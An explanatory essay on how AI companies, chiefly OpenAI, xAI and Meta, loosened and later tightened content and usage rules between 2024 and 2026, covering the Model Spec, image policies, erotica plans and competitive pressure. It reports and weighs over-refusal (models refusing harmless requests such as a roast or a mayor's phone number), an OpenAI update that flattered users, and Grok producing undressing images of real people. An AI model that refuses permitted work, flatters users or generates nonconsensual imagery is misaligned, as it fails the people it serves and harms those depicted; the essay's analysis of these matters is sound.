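# How AI companies loosened their content and usage rules, 2024 to 2026

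## What AI content rules are and how they changed from 2024 to 2026

AI content rules are the limits a company sets on what its models may produce, such as which questions a chatbot will answer, which pictures an image generator will draw, and which stories it will decline to write. Companies write most of these rules themselves and can change them when they like. Several did so between 2024 and 2026, and in the first two years the changes mostly made the rules more permissive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rewrote the public description of how its models should behave, let its image tool draw public figures, and announced that it would allow erotica for adults. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its Grok image generator a "spicy" mode. A leak revealed that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.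 The companies later withdrew some of these permissions.

Unlike a content rule, a usage policy is part of the contract with customers and sets out what they may do with a model. A headline about a company "loosening its rules" can refer to either, so working out what changed requires knowing which one is meant.

### Where a limit can sit

A company that wants to prevent some kind of output can train the model to decline, forbid the use in its usage policy, run automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs, or act against the accounts of people who misuse the model. OpenAI is a convenient example because it has publicly described all four methods.

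The *Model Spec*, a public document OpenAI first published in May 2024, sets out the behaviour the company trains its models towards. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) lists only sexual content involving minors as prohibited, meaning the model should never produce it. The model should withhold restricted content, which includes working instructions for a weapon and people's private details, unless the user has provided the material and wants it translated, summarized or tidied up. It may produce sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, where a medical, historical or artistic context makes it appropriate.

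Each rule in the Spec also has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, not even OpenAI through system messages, the instructions it can add to a chat. Developers and users cannot switch off a "system" rule, but OpenAI can vary it by product or by the user's age. Rules at lower levels are defaults that developers or users can change. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule, but the ban on erotica is a system rule, so OpenAI could lift the erotica ban for verified adults without changing the rest of the document.

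A model can decline a request with a safe completion, which gives the harmless part of what the user asked for and leaves out the dangerous detail. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. The approved reply withholds the weapon instructions and offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in ordinary fields such as robotics.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models are meant to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI tries to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models actually do. It says the models fall short because training can lag behind a new version, can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and never covers every unusual case that comes up in use. A new sentence in the Spec may therefore take months to show in ChatGPT's answers, or may show only inconsistently.

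OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 29, 2025, apply to people and forbid them to use its services for harassment, non-consensual intimate content and weapons development, among other things. OpenAI leaves spam and scams largely to these policies and to system-level measures, because the harm depends on what someone does with the text afterwards. For example, a friendly email becomes spam if someone sends it to fifty thousand strangers. In a similar case in the Spec, a shopkeeper asks how shoplifters work. The model should answer in general terms, even though a shoplifter could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI treats such deception as human misuse and may act against the account.

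Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, together with tools from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child abuse. Because a filter checks content independently of the model, it can stop a picture that a user got past the model's own safeguards, but it can also block an acceptable one.

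Account enforcement comes last. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and users can appeal the decision. Enforcement can also take into account patterns that no single request would reveal.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types in the name of a well-known film actor and asks ChatGPT for a picture of that actor having sex.

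Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should decline because the ban on erotica covers pictures as well as text. It might offer an ordinary portrait of the actor instead. OpenAI was by then considering a "grown-up mode" but promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) even in that mode.

A user might get around the model by describing the actor's face instead of giving the name. The usage policy still applies, because it bars non-consensual intimate content regardless of how the user makes it. The policy can't block the picture, but it gives the company grounds to act. Filters can block it, either by flagging the wording of the request or by flagging the finished picture before the user sees it. A user who keeps trying new phrasings may lose the account even without ever getting a picture.

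In March 2025, OpenAI began letting its new image tool draw public figures from a text prompt, unless they had opted out through a form. An actor's name alone was no longer a reason to refuse a request. A request for a sexual image of the actor was still prohibited, because OpenAI's policy for its image and video tools bans users from creating or distributing non-consensual intimate imagery. If OpenAI had also launched its adult mode, nudity would have been acceptable for verified adults, but the request would still have failed because the actor had not consented.

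The layers can also conflict in ways that annoy users. In late 2025, a user waiting for the adult content OpenAI had promised started a thread on its forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The complaint had a basis, because OpenAI's list of forbidden uses named sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, while the Spec still required the model to refuse erotica in general. The poster also cited ChatGPT's answer that it would never allow explicit content again, but a chatbot's prediction of its maker's plans is very weak evidence.

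A company can also change its rules by changing only the contract. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses, The Intercept (2024) reported. The change involved no retraining, but it widened the range of possible customers. In an explanation quoted by Naval Technology, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools and wanted clarity about whether such work was allowed.

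### Over-refusal, nudification and CSAM

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a request that is harmless under the company's own rules. In one example from OpenAI's Spec, a user types "legal insider trading" and gets an apology and a warning about crime, although company insiders may lawfully trade their own shares if they follow the regulations. In another, a Toronto resident asks for the mayor's office number and gets a reply that the model cannot share private information.

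Whether a refusal counts as an over-refusal depends on the company's own rules. In October 2025, refusing to write an explicit story was not an over-refusal, because the Spec called for the refusal. A company can therefore reduce refusals in two ways. It can train the model to follow the existing rules more closely, which leaves the limits unchanged, or it can rewrite the rules so that a previously correct refusal becomes a mistake. Users see a more willing chatbot in both cases, and a drop in refusals alone doesn't show which change the company made.

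Nudification is the use of AI to make a real person in a photograph appear undressed. Unlike the film-actor request, which starts with only a name, it starts with a photograph, so it can be used against anyone whose picture is online, such as classmates, colleagues and former partners. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and includes AI-generated images where the law covers them. OpenAI's root rule also covers written fiction, though the model may still discuss abuse in non-graphic, educational terms.

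### The changes in order

"Looser" here means a company allowed, or planned to allow, more than before. "Tighter" means a company or a legislature pulled back. "Reorganized" means the text of the rules changed more than the limits did.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy | Looser |
| May 2024 | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec | Reorganized |
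| February 2025 | OpenAI rewrites the Spec around "intellectual freedom" | Looser |
| March 2025 | OpenAI lets its image tool draw public figures who have not opted out | Looser |
| August 2025 | xAI adds a "spicy" mode to Grok's image generator | Looser |
| August 2025 | A leak reveals that Meta's guidelines allowed "sensual" chats with children | Looser |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces erotica for verified adults | Looser |
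| January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok after users undress real people with it | Tighter |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves its adult mode | Tighter |
| October 2026 | OpenAI rebuilds the Spec around five values | Reorganized |
| December 2026 | An EU ban on nudification systems takes effect | Tighter |

The February 2025 rewrite of the Model Spec was probably OpenAI's most far-reaching change. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion so long as the model causes no significant harm, and it kept its bans on bomb instructions and privacy violations. It also intended the section on limits to cover every reason a model should refuse, which drew less notice. A complete list can loosen the rules more than deleting any one of them, because the model should then not refuse for a reason that isn't listed. OpenAI also announced that it would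 stop writing a blog post for every update, so readers have to compare versions to follow the smaller changes.

Meta's guidelines were leaked in August 2025 but existed before then, so the date of the leak is not evidence that Meta relaxed any rules that month.

OpenAI largely reversed Altman's announcement by shelving adult mode. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes Altman's wish to "treat adult users like adults", but the Spec that OpenAI issued later the same month still barred the model from writing erotica. OpenAI never released the feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed it twice and then put it aside indefinitely. Grok users, however, did flood X, Musk's social network, with undressing images, some of them of minors. TechSpot reported that the outcry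 led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes.

The Spec of October 2026 seems, on balance, to have reorganized OpenAI's rules rather than moved their limits, though it is a close call. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the update as a reorganization around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company adjusted some defaults and retired most of its detailed style guidance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the red lines unchanged. There were shifts in both directions. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to a level that users can override,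 and it added a section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown.

The EU ban is the only entry that a company did not choose. It covers AI systems that generate CSAM, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* summary, providers may not put such systems on the EU market unless they have adequate technical safeguards against making this material. A rule in the usage policy would probably not meet that condition, so providers would probably need to rely on training and filters. The regulation that introduced the ban, published in July 2026, also gave companies more time by extending the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley.

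Companies loosened some limits while they tightened others, often within weeks and at different layers. In the table, every loosening falls before November 2025 and every tightening after the new year, but less prominent changes don't fit that pattern. In October 2025, the month of the erotica announcement, OpenAI also described how it sent conversations with signs of acute distress to its more careful reasoning models. By March 2026 it had added principles for users under 18 to the Spec, the first of which, as OpenAI put it, is to put teen safety first even when that conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) added approval requirements for national security uses to the policy from which the company had deleted the military ban almost three years earlier.

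That leaves three questions. Were the looser rules an overdue correction to models that refused harmless requests? Did competition produce them, with each company lowering its standards because a rival had done so or might do so? And does a company that relaxes its rules on erotica, insults or pictures of celebrities also become more likely to weaken its safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as AI helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or humans losing control of AI?

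## The case that the changes corrected excessive refusal

People who defend the looser rules argue that needless refusals are easy to overlook because nobody records them. A novelist or a nurse whose ordinary question is refused gives up or tries another tool, whereas a chatbot that helps someone do harm leaves a victim and perhaps a news story. On this view, the people who wrote the early rules worried almost entirely about harmful answers, and with the 2025 changes they began to consider needless refusals too.

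OpenAI made the argument most fully in its February 2025 Model Spec and in an essay that its model behaviour lead, Joanne Jang, published the following month when the new image tool came out.

### Intellectual freedom in the February 2025 Model Spec

OpenAI wrote in the Spec's section on assuming good intentions that, outside the limits the Spec lists, the model should encourage "intellectual freedom" and should never refuse a request unless a rule or a higher-ranking instruction requires it to. This is because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may "shut out some viewpoints from public life", as OpenAI put it, if it always avoids the same subject.

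The principle also rules out some behaviour short of refusal. Under the Spec, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the founder to answer ethical questions. The model should also never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should give the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres. It should refuse if the person says they are building the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy, even though the formula is in any school textbook. OpenAI reasons that helping after a person has declared an illegal purpose would amount to endorsing it.

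A user who doesn't reveal a bad purpose gets the same help as everyone else, as does a shoplifter who poses as a shopkeeper. OpenAI chose this over treating every user with suspicion.

Many of the Spec's worked examples count a refusal as an error. A model breaks the rules if it won't translate into German a question about whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get some, won't tease a short, balding computer science professor who has asked for a roast, or simply turns away a voter who wants to hear the case against his preferred candidate. These examples matter because OpenAI tests its models against the Spec, and a model that refused everything would pass if the rules described only bad answers.

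The February version already had the prohibited, restricted and sensitive classes, which differ in the exceptions they allow.

| Class | What it covers | When the model may still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, even when the user supplies the text and only wants it translated |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for weapons or drugs, private personal details, political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups | Only when it reworks material the user has supplied and adds nothing dangerous |
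| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, hateful or extremist material | In a suitable context, such as medicine, history or news, or when it reworks the user's own material |

OpenAI argues that the exception for reworking a user's material has little effect, because the user already has the text and many simpler tools can translate it or correct its spelling. The model must not fill in missing steps or fix mistakes in dangerous instructions, because that would give the user something new.

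OpenAI also wrote in the Spec that, to maximize users' freedom, it treats only sexual content involving minors as prohibited. "Prohibited" is the name of the class that has no exceptions, and the model must still refuse some requests outside that class. A methamphetamine recipe with quantities and temperatures, for example, belongs to the restricted class, and the model must withhold it from everyone, including chemistry students and historians.

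### What the Spec allowed on erotica

OpenAI wrote in its Model Spec that the model "should not generate erotica" except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where such content is appropriate. Some press reports in February 2025 announced that ChatGPT could now write erotica, which the text does not support. The misreading probably came from the word "creative", since an erotic story is creative writing.

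One of the Spec's examples shows that it did not permit explicit erotica. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model may decline or write a scene with sexual tension that never becomes explicit, but the Spec marks an explicit version as a violation. In a comment beside the rule, OpenAI also said it was exploring a "grown-up mode", which it would have had little reason to do if the Spec already allowed such content.

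A novelist could expect help with a love scene that fades out before it becomes explicit, and a teenager who asked what happens during intercourse could expect a biological explanation instead of a refusal. These modest permissions fit the idea of correcting over-refusal fairly well, though allowing explicit stories on request would have been a different kind of change.

OpenAI also had some evidence that it was mostly enforcing its rules better, not just rewriting them. It tested its models on difficult prompts for each principle in the Spec and found that they followed it significantly better than its best system of May 2024 had. OpenAI believed that most of the improvement came from better training and some from changes to the rules. This gives the correction view only limited support, because OpenAI was interpreting its own test, and the test covered the whole Spec, including matters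 such as style that have nothing to do with refusals.

### What later versions kept and changed

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI kept the wording on intellectual freedom and the single prohibited item. The most visible change was in how the model refuses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made safe completion the standard style in September 2025. In the February version, the model was to answer a request for a sexual story about a high-school student with a one-line apology. In the October version, it was to refuse just as firmly, explain why, and offer a story without sexual detail about the psychological and legal consequences of such a relationship. OpenAI kept the curt refusal for cases of clear malice, such as a request for help multiplying a pathogen.

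In September 2025, OpenAI made a less visible change that probably mattered more for what came later. Until then, its fixed rules and its system messages had equal authority, and the ban on erotica stood at the same level as the ban on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI then separated the root and system levels, and by October the erotica ban was at the system level, the lower of the two. The model's answers didn't have to change, but the separation made a later loosening much easier.

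The October 2025 version also applied the principle to governments. If a country's law requires the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The February version only required the model to obey the law.

In October 2026 OpenAI kept the red lines at the top of its Spec but changed the emphasis of its root rules, which now focus more on exposing private information and breaking the law, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thought this change was for the worse, though he found that both versions contained most of the key elements. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to argue for one side, but Newsroom America reports that it should not guess they want this just because they seem likely to enjoy the answer.

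The new text also develops the 2025 version's recurring worry about paternalism. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would want on reflection as the user's decision. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That is a weakness for content rules, since people seldom argue about easy requests.

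### The March 2025 image rules

The argument is harder to make for images than for text. A fake photograph can humiliate someone in a way a paragraph rarely does, and people who never used the tool may see it and believe it. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, said this difference made her team weigh these rules more heavily than those for other launches. She still defended a more permissive policy, describing it as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm.

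The rule on public figures changed most. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image models had safeguards meant to block any picture of a public figure. The new tool could draw adult public figures unless they opted out. Jang said OpenAI did not want to decide who is important enough to deserve special protection, so it left the choice to the people who could be depicted. She also pointed out that news, satire and the interests of the person in the picture are hard to separate. A cartoon of a prime minister is normal political speech, but under the old approach the tool could not draw one that named its target.

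Her example of physical traits is the most persuasive in the essay. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian. Its designers presumably meant to avoid giving offence, but the refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian is offensive. The refusals did harm, and it is hard to name anything they protected in ordinary cases. Someone could use the same edit to mock a colleague, but that is a reason to act against mockery rather than refuse the edit altogether.

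Jang argued that a complete ban on swastikas would also remove them from educational and cultural pictures. A history teacher may want an illustration of a Nazi rally, and the symbol has a much older religious meaning in Asia. Her team was still working on technical methods to identify and refuse harmful uses, so OpenAI loosened this rule before it had finished the methods that the looser rule depends on.

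When a decision affected people under 18, however, Jang wrote that OpenAI chose the stronger protection. According to the image tool's system card, which OpenAI published in March 2025, the company tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. It also added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style, even though the same launch loosened the rules on depicting celebrities.

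OpenAI tightened other rules over the following months. In October 2025 it extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and added a root-level section that discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional dependence. In December 2025 it wrote separate principles for teenagers, and in August 2026 it clarified how the model should behave when teenagers treat it as a friend or partner. In October 2026 OpenAI planned to cut back practical information about weapons for users under 18, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

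These measures are some evidence for the defenders' view, because a company that only wanted fewer rules would have had little reason to write new ones about delusions and dependence. That evidence is weakened by the fact that most of the measures came after the permissive changes.

Jang's decisions rest on a general claim about how people judge risk. She wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest inside a company and are the easiest to adopt. Her team would catch itself asking whether the world needed better memes if someone could use them to hurt people. She thought the question was flawed because it assumed that small, everyday pleasures must be justified against an imagined worst case. She added that people rarely think about what is lost through inaction, including all the uses that never come about because a company feared the worst. She had often seen users do things with a new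 tool that nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

She is right that people neglect these losses, but she doesn't show how large they are. A bad enough worst case can outweigh a great many small pleasures, so this part of the dispute depends on the size of the losses and of the possible harm.

### A worked example of the trade-off

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful and the rest are harmless. Under a strict rule, it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Under a looser rule, those rates fall to 80% and 2%.

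| | Strict rule | Looser rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 99,900 | 19,980 | 79,920 fewer |
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 200 | 100 more |

The looser rule removes four fifths of the needless refusals but also doubles the number of harmful answers, so its supporters and critics can both cite accurate figures.

If each needless refusal counts as one unit of damage and each harmful answer as *H* units, the strict rule does 99,900 + 100*H* units of damage in total, and the looser rule does 19,980 + 200*H*. The looser rule does less damage only if 100*H* is less than 79,920, which means a harmful answer must be less than about 799 times as bad as a needless refusal.

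799 seems far too high for a rude caricature of a senator, so the looser rule is clearly better there. It seems too low for a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl, because most people would probably let 800 strangers go without a harmless picture to spare one child that. No plausible number of users spared annoyance would make up for one person getting real help with a biological weapon. A company should therefore not loosen all its rules by the same amount. OpenAI's three classes roughly follow this principle, because they allow the fewest exceptions where *H* is largest.

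The answer also depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the looser rule would spare 79,200 harmless requests and let through 1,000 more harmful ones. The break-even point would fall from 799 to about 79. The same rule can therefore suit a writing assistant but be reckless in an image editor that accepts photographs of strangers, if the editor attracts more users who intend harm.

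If safe completion still gives a refused user three quarters of what they needed, a needless refusal loses them a quarter of a unit, and the break-even point drops to about 200. Better refusals therefore weaken the case for looser rules, even though OpenAI pursued both in the same year.

The looser rule in the example lets through more harm, but fewer refusals don't always have that effect. If OpenAI got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, it could refuse 2% of the harmless requests and still catch 90% of the harmful ones. Then 79,920 people would get their answers and nobody would be worse off. Jang claims some of this improvement for the image rules, crediting "more precise technical levers" along with the change of outlook. How far the 2025 changes count as a correction depends heavily on how much they came from better detection and how much from accepting more harmful answers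 in return for fewer refusals. Better detection is an improvement on almost anyone's values, but reasonable people can reject that trade. Jang's essay gives no figures that would separate the two.

Refusals and deepfakes harm different people, which the sum leaves out. A refusal affects the user who wanted a picture, while a deepfake harms the person shown in it, who may never have used ChatGPT. Adding the harms together assumes that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another, and the victim of a deepfake has no particular reason to accept that.

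### Who decides what counts as harm

Some people outside OpenAI also saw the changes as a correction. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, welcomed Jang's essay in March 2025. He recalled that when only OpenAI had models worth using, they seemed to be spreading San Francisco's cultural values to the whole world. Although he shares many of those values, he was glad to see the company relax.

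Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, had made a related complaint in 2024. They asked leading chatbots to write social media posts on disputed subjects. All of the chatbots refused to write against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, while most agreed to write in favour. This is a problem whichever opinion one holds, since a cautious rule applied to both sides would at least have been even-handed. OpenAI's concern about shutting out viewpoints is about this kind of imbalance.

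The main objection is that the new test leaves a great deal to the company's judgment. Jang wrote that AI lab employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create, but someone at the lab still has to decide what "real-world harm" means and when erotica or a swastika is "appropriate". She described her team asking whether its discomfort came from personal taste or from a real danger, which is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether the team answered honestly.

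Defenders can reply that strict rules also require a company to make judgments, and about more requests. If OpenAI employees are poor judges of what is offensive, they should judge less, as the narrower test requires. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama would add an outside standard, since they measured company policies against international human rights law.

OpenAI can also point out that it publishes its rules. In its account of the Spec, OpenAI says a core reason for the document is that people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. Anyone can read the train story and object to where OpenAI drew the line. The company also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, and it changed some of the text as a result. It conceded that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views. The September 2025 version included further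 changes based on public input.

This answers part of the objection. Publishing the Spec lets outsiders criticize the rules, but OpenAI still decides whether to act on the criticism, and they cannot tell from the Spec how often the model or the filters apply a vague word such as "appropriate" correctly. Consulting 1,000 people is better than consulting no one, but those people have no vote on the rules.

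The opt-out list gives people a real decision, but it suits some better than others. A film star has an agent who will hear about the form and fill it in. A town councillor may learn of it only after a fake picture has circulated. The list does little for private individuals, because the model has usually never learned their faces and a user who wanted to misuse their likeness would upload a photograph. One reader asked under Jang's essay what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures. An opt-in list would protect all of these people better, but it would make most political satire impossible, since few politicians would volunteer.

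Fewer refusals also please customers, and OpenAI knows this. In the February 2025 Spec, it said it gave developers so much freedom to set their own restrictions because it trusted that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI faces the same competition, so when its staff have to decide whether a disputed kind of picture does real harm, deciding that it doesn't is better for business.

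## The case that competition wore standards down

Critics of the looser rules think this commercial interest explains most of the changes. A company that relaxes a rule gains users at once, while the harm often falls on other people, and rivals that keep the rule may lose users to it. The critics fear a race to the bottom, in which even well-meaning firms lower their standards to keep up.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that AI firms may have too little incentive to act responsibly and that competition may weaken it further. Each firm would then want the whole industry to be careful but would not want to be careful alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates why the incentive is weak to begin with using fake intimate imagery, which harms the person depicted. The company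 may pay only if a court finds it liable, a point *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) makes about social harms from AI in general.

### Who makes this case

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, made this case in an October 2025 New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. In 2021 his team found that a customer's text-based game was producing sexual stories, some of them involving children, and OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says the company didn't object to erotica itself but had no safe way to manage the intense attachments users were forming to chatbots. He expected OpenAI to show that it had solved this problem before lifting the ban, and he thinks Altman offered little evidence of that when he announced erotica for verified adults. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, once warned of a competitive race that would leave no time for safety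 precautions, and Adler believes the company has now joined that race.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had raised similar worries in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. She tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes her as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If she is right, OpenAI's inexperience does not explain all the later harm.

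The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues in *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* that AI's biggest problem is structural, because competition pushes companies to sacrifice safety whatever they have promised. Writing about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, the consumer group Public Citizen complained of a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of OpenAI rushing out products without the guardrails they need, Fortune (2025) reported. Robbie Torney, AI programme director at Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's technology, says in Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) that people give away more personal information the longer they chat with an AI "friend". Meta can use those chats to train its models, so it has a reason to prefer long ones.

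David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, links weaker guardrails on images of real people to companies' need to prove that their user numbers are growing. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that xAI deliberately removed Grok's safeguards, or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

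### The race as a game between two firms

A small game shows how two firms could end up with rules that neither wants. Suppose companies A and B sell competing chatbots, and each chooses strict or loose content rules. The payoffs are invented profit figures. In the last two columns, any firm that loosens its rules loses 15 units to fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

| A's rules | B's rules | A earns | B earns | A earns, with penalty | B earns, with penalty |
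|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Loose | Strict | 60 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Strict | Loose | 35 | 60 | 35 | 45 |
| Loose | Loose | 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 |

Without the penalty, A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If B stays strict, A earns 60 by loosening and 50 by staying strict. If B loosens, A earns 45 by loosening and 35 by staying strict. A therefore earns 10 more by loosening, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both loosen and earn 45 each, though they would have earned 50 each if both had stayed strict.

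The penalty makes staying strict the better choice for A, whatever B does. If B stays strict, A now earns 50 by staying strict and 45 by loosening. If B loosens, A earns 35 by staying strict and 30 by loosening. Because neither firm loosens, neither pays the penalty.

Any expected penalty above 10 is enough to do this. If a firm has only a one-in-ten chance of paying, the penalty has to exceed 100. Delay also weakens the penalty. Grok's daily downloads rose 72% in the first weeks of January 2026 from the same period in December, while users were digitally undressing real people with it. Minnesota's law against nudification, which carries civil penalties, did not take effect until that August, and Electrek reported that xAI sued to block it. For other kinds of harm, the cost has mostly come through the courts. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025.

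The companies could also agree to stay strict. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that AI labs coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, though it accepts that customers or the fear of costly regulation can sometimes make safety profitable. In the game, an agreement without a penalty is fragile, because a firm that breaks it earns 60 instead of 50. An invented case in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on strategic dilemmas, adds another temptation. In it, a lab that quietly loosens its safeguards wins its rival's borderline customers and still benefits from the rival's strictness, which keeps many bad actors out.

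The result depends heavily on the 45 in the last row, which is based on the assumption that the firms lose something when both loosen, perhaps because scandals put people off chatbots altogether. If looser rules instead made chatbots more useful and brought in new customers, both firms might earn 55. Both would then gain from loosening, and there would be no race to the bottom between them. Defenders of the changes see them roughly this way. The table also leaves out harm to anyone else, so even 55 each could be a bad result overall.

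### Evidence of motive

In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all OpenAI employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman announced erotica for adults the same month, but the reporting doesn't show that the memo led to that decision.

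A second memo comes closer to content rules. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and asked for a faster, more reliable and more personal chatbot that could "answer a wider range of questions", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). The quoted phrase could equally mean fewer refusals or better knowledge of obscure subjects. The "code red" may also have been less unusual than it sounded, since Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses the label to make staff concentrate on one goal.

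An episode from April 2025 is better evidence because it shows what OpenAI did when measures of growth conflicted with its staff's judgment. The company was testing an update to ChatGPT's default model, known internally as HH. Test users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The model behaviour team, which Jang led, thought the update felt wrong because it flattered people and tried too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday. Users complained that it praised absurd ideas, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

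No content rule changed in that episode, but it still weakens the case for correction, which relies on OpenAI's staff to tell harmless permissions from harmful ones. The responsible team did object, and OpenAI overruled it because of a usage figure. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it tracks whether people return because that shows the product is useful, but flattery also brought people back.

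Evidence from the other companies ties growth more directly to relaxed rules. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" while xAI was relaxing its limits on sexual material. *Grok's nonconsensual porn problem is part of a long, gross legacy* recounts that Musk also defended Grok's permissiveness by citing VHS's victory over Betamax in the video market, which he attributed partly to VHS having "allowed spicy mode". According to WLS-AM, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly pushed for looser guardrails on Meta's chatbots after telling staff he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, though a spokesman denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

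Companies have also advertised permissiveness. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios in *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) that he didn't know why a company would advertise this, since refusals are part of making a model usable for many people. Other experts saw the move as an overture to the Trump administration. Interest.co.nz reported that Meta also described Llama 4's political lean as comparable to Grok's, so Meta was at least comparing itself with a more permissive rival. Dodge's criticism goes too far, though, because a model that declines to discuss a disputed tax policy protects nobody, and a company that fixes this has reason to mention it.

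### Copying a rival and wanting more use

"Competition" here covers two motives: matching rivals and wanting more use. A firm that loosened a rule to match a rival would have kept it if the rival had kept its own. If the firm wanted more use, it would relax the rule even without rivals, because a monopolist also gains when people chat for longer. An agreement among companies could stop the copying, but it would do little about the desire for more use.

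The case that companies copied one another is strongest for images. In August 2024 xAI's Grok-2 let users generate images of politicians in almost any situation, and Fortune (2024) judged this hands-off approach central to its appeal. OpenAI began allowing images of public figures seven months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that xAI's looser tools may have put pressure on OpenAI to keep pace, though this is a reporter's inference from the timing.

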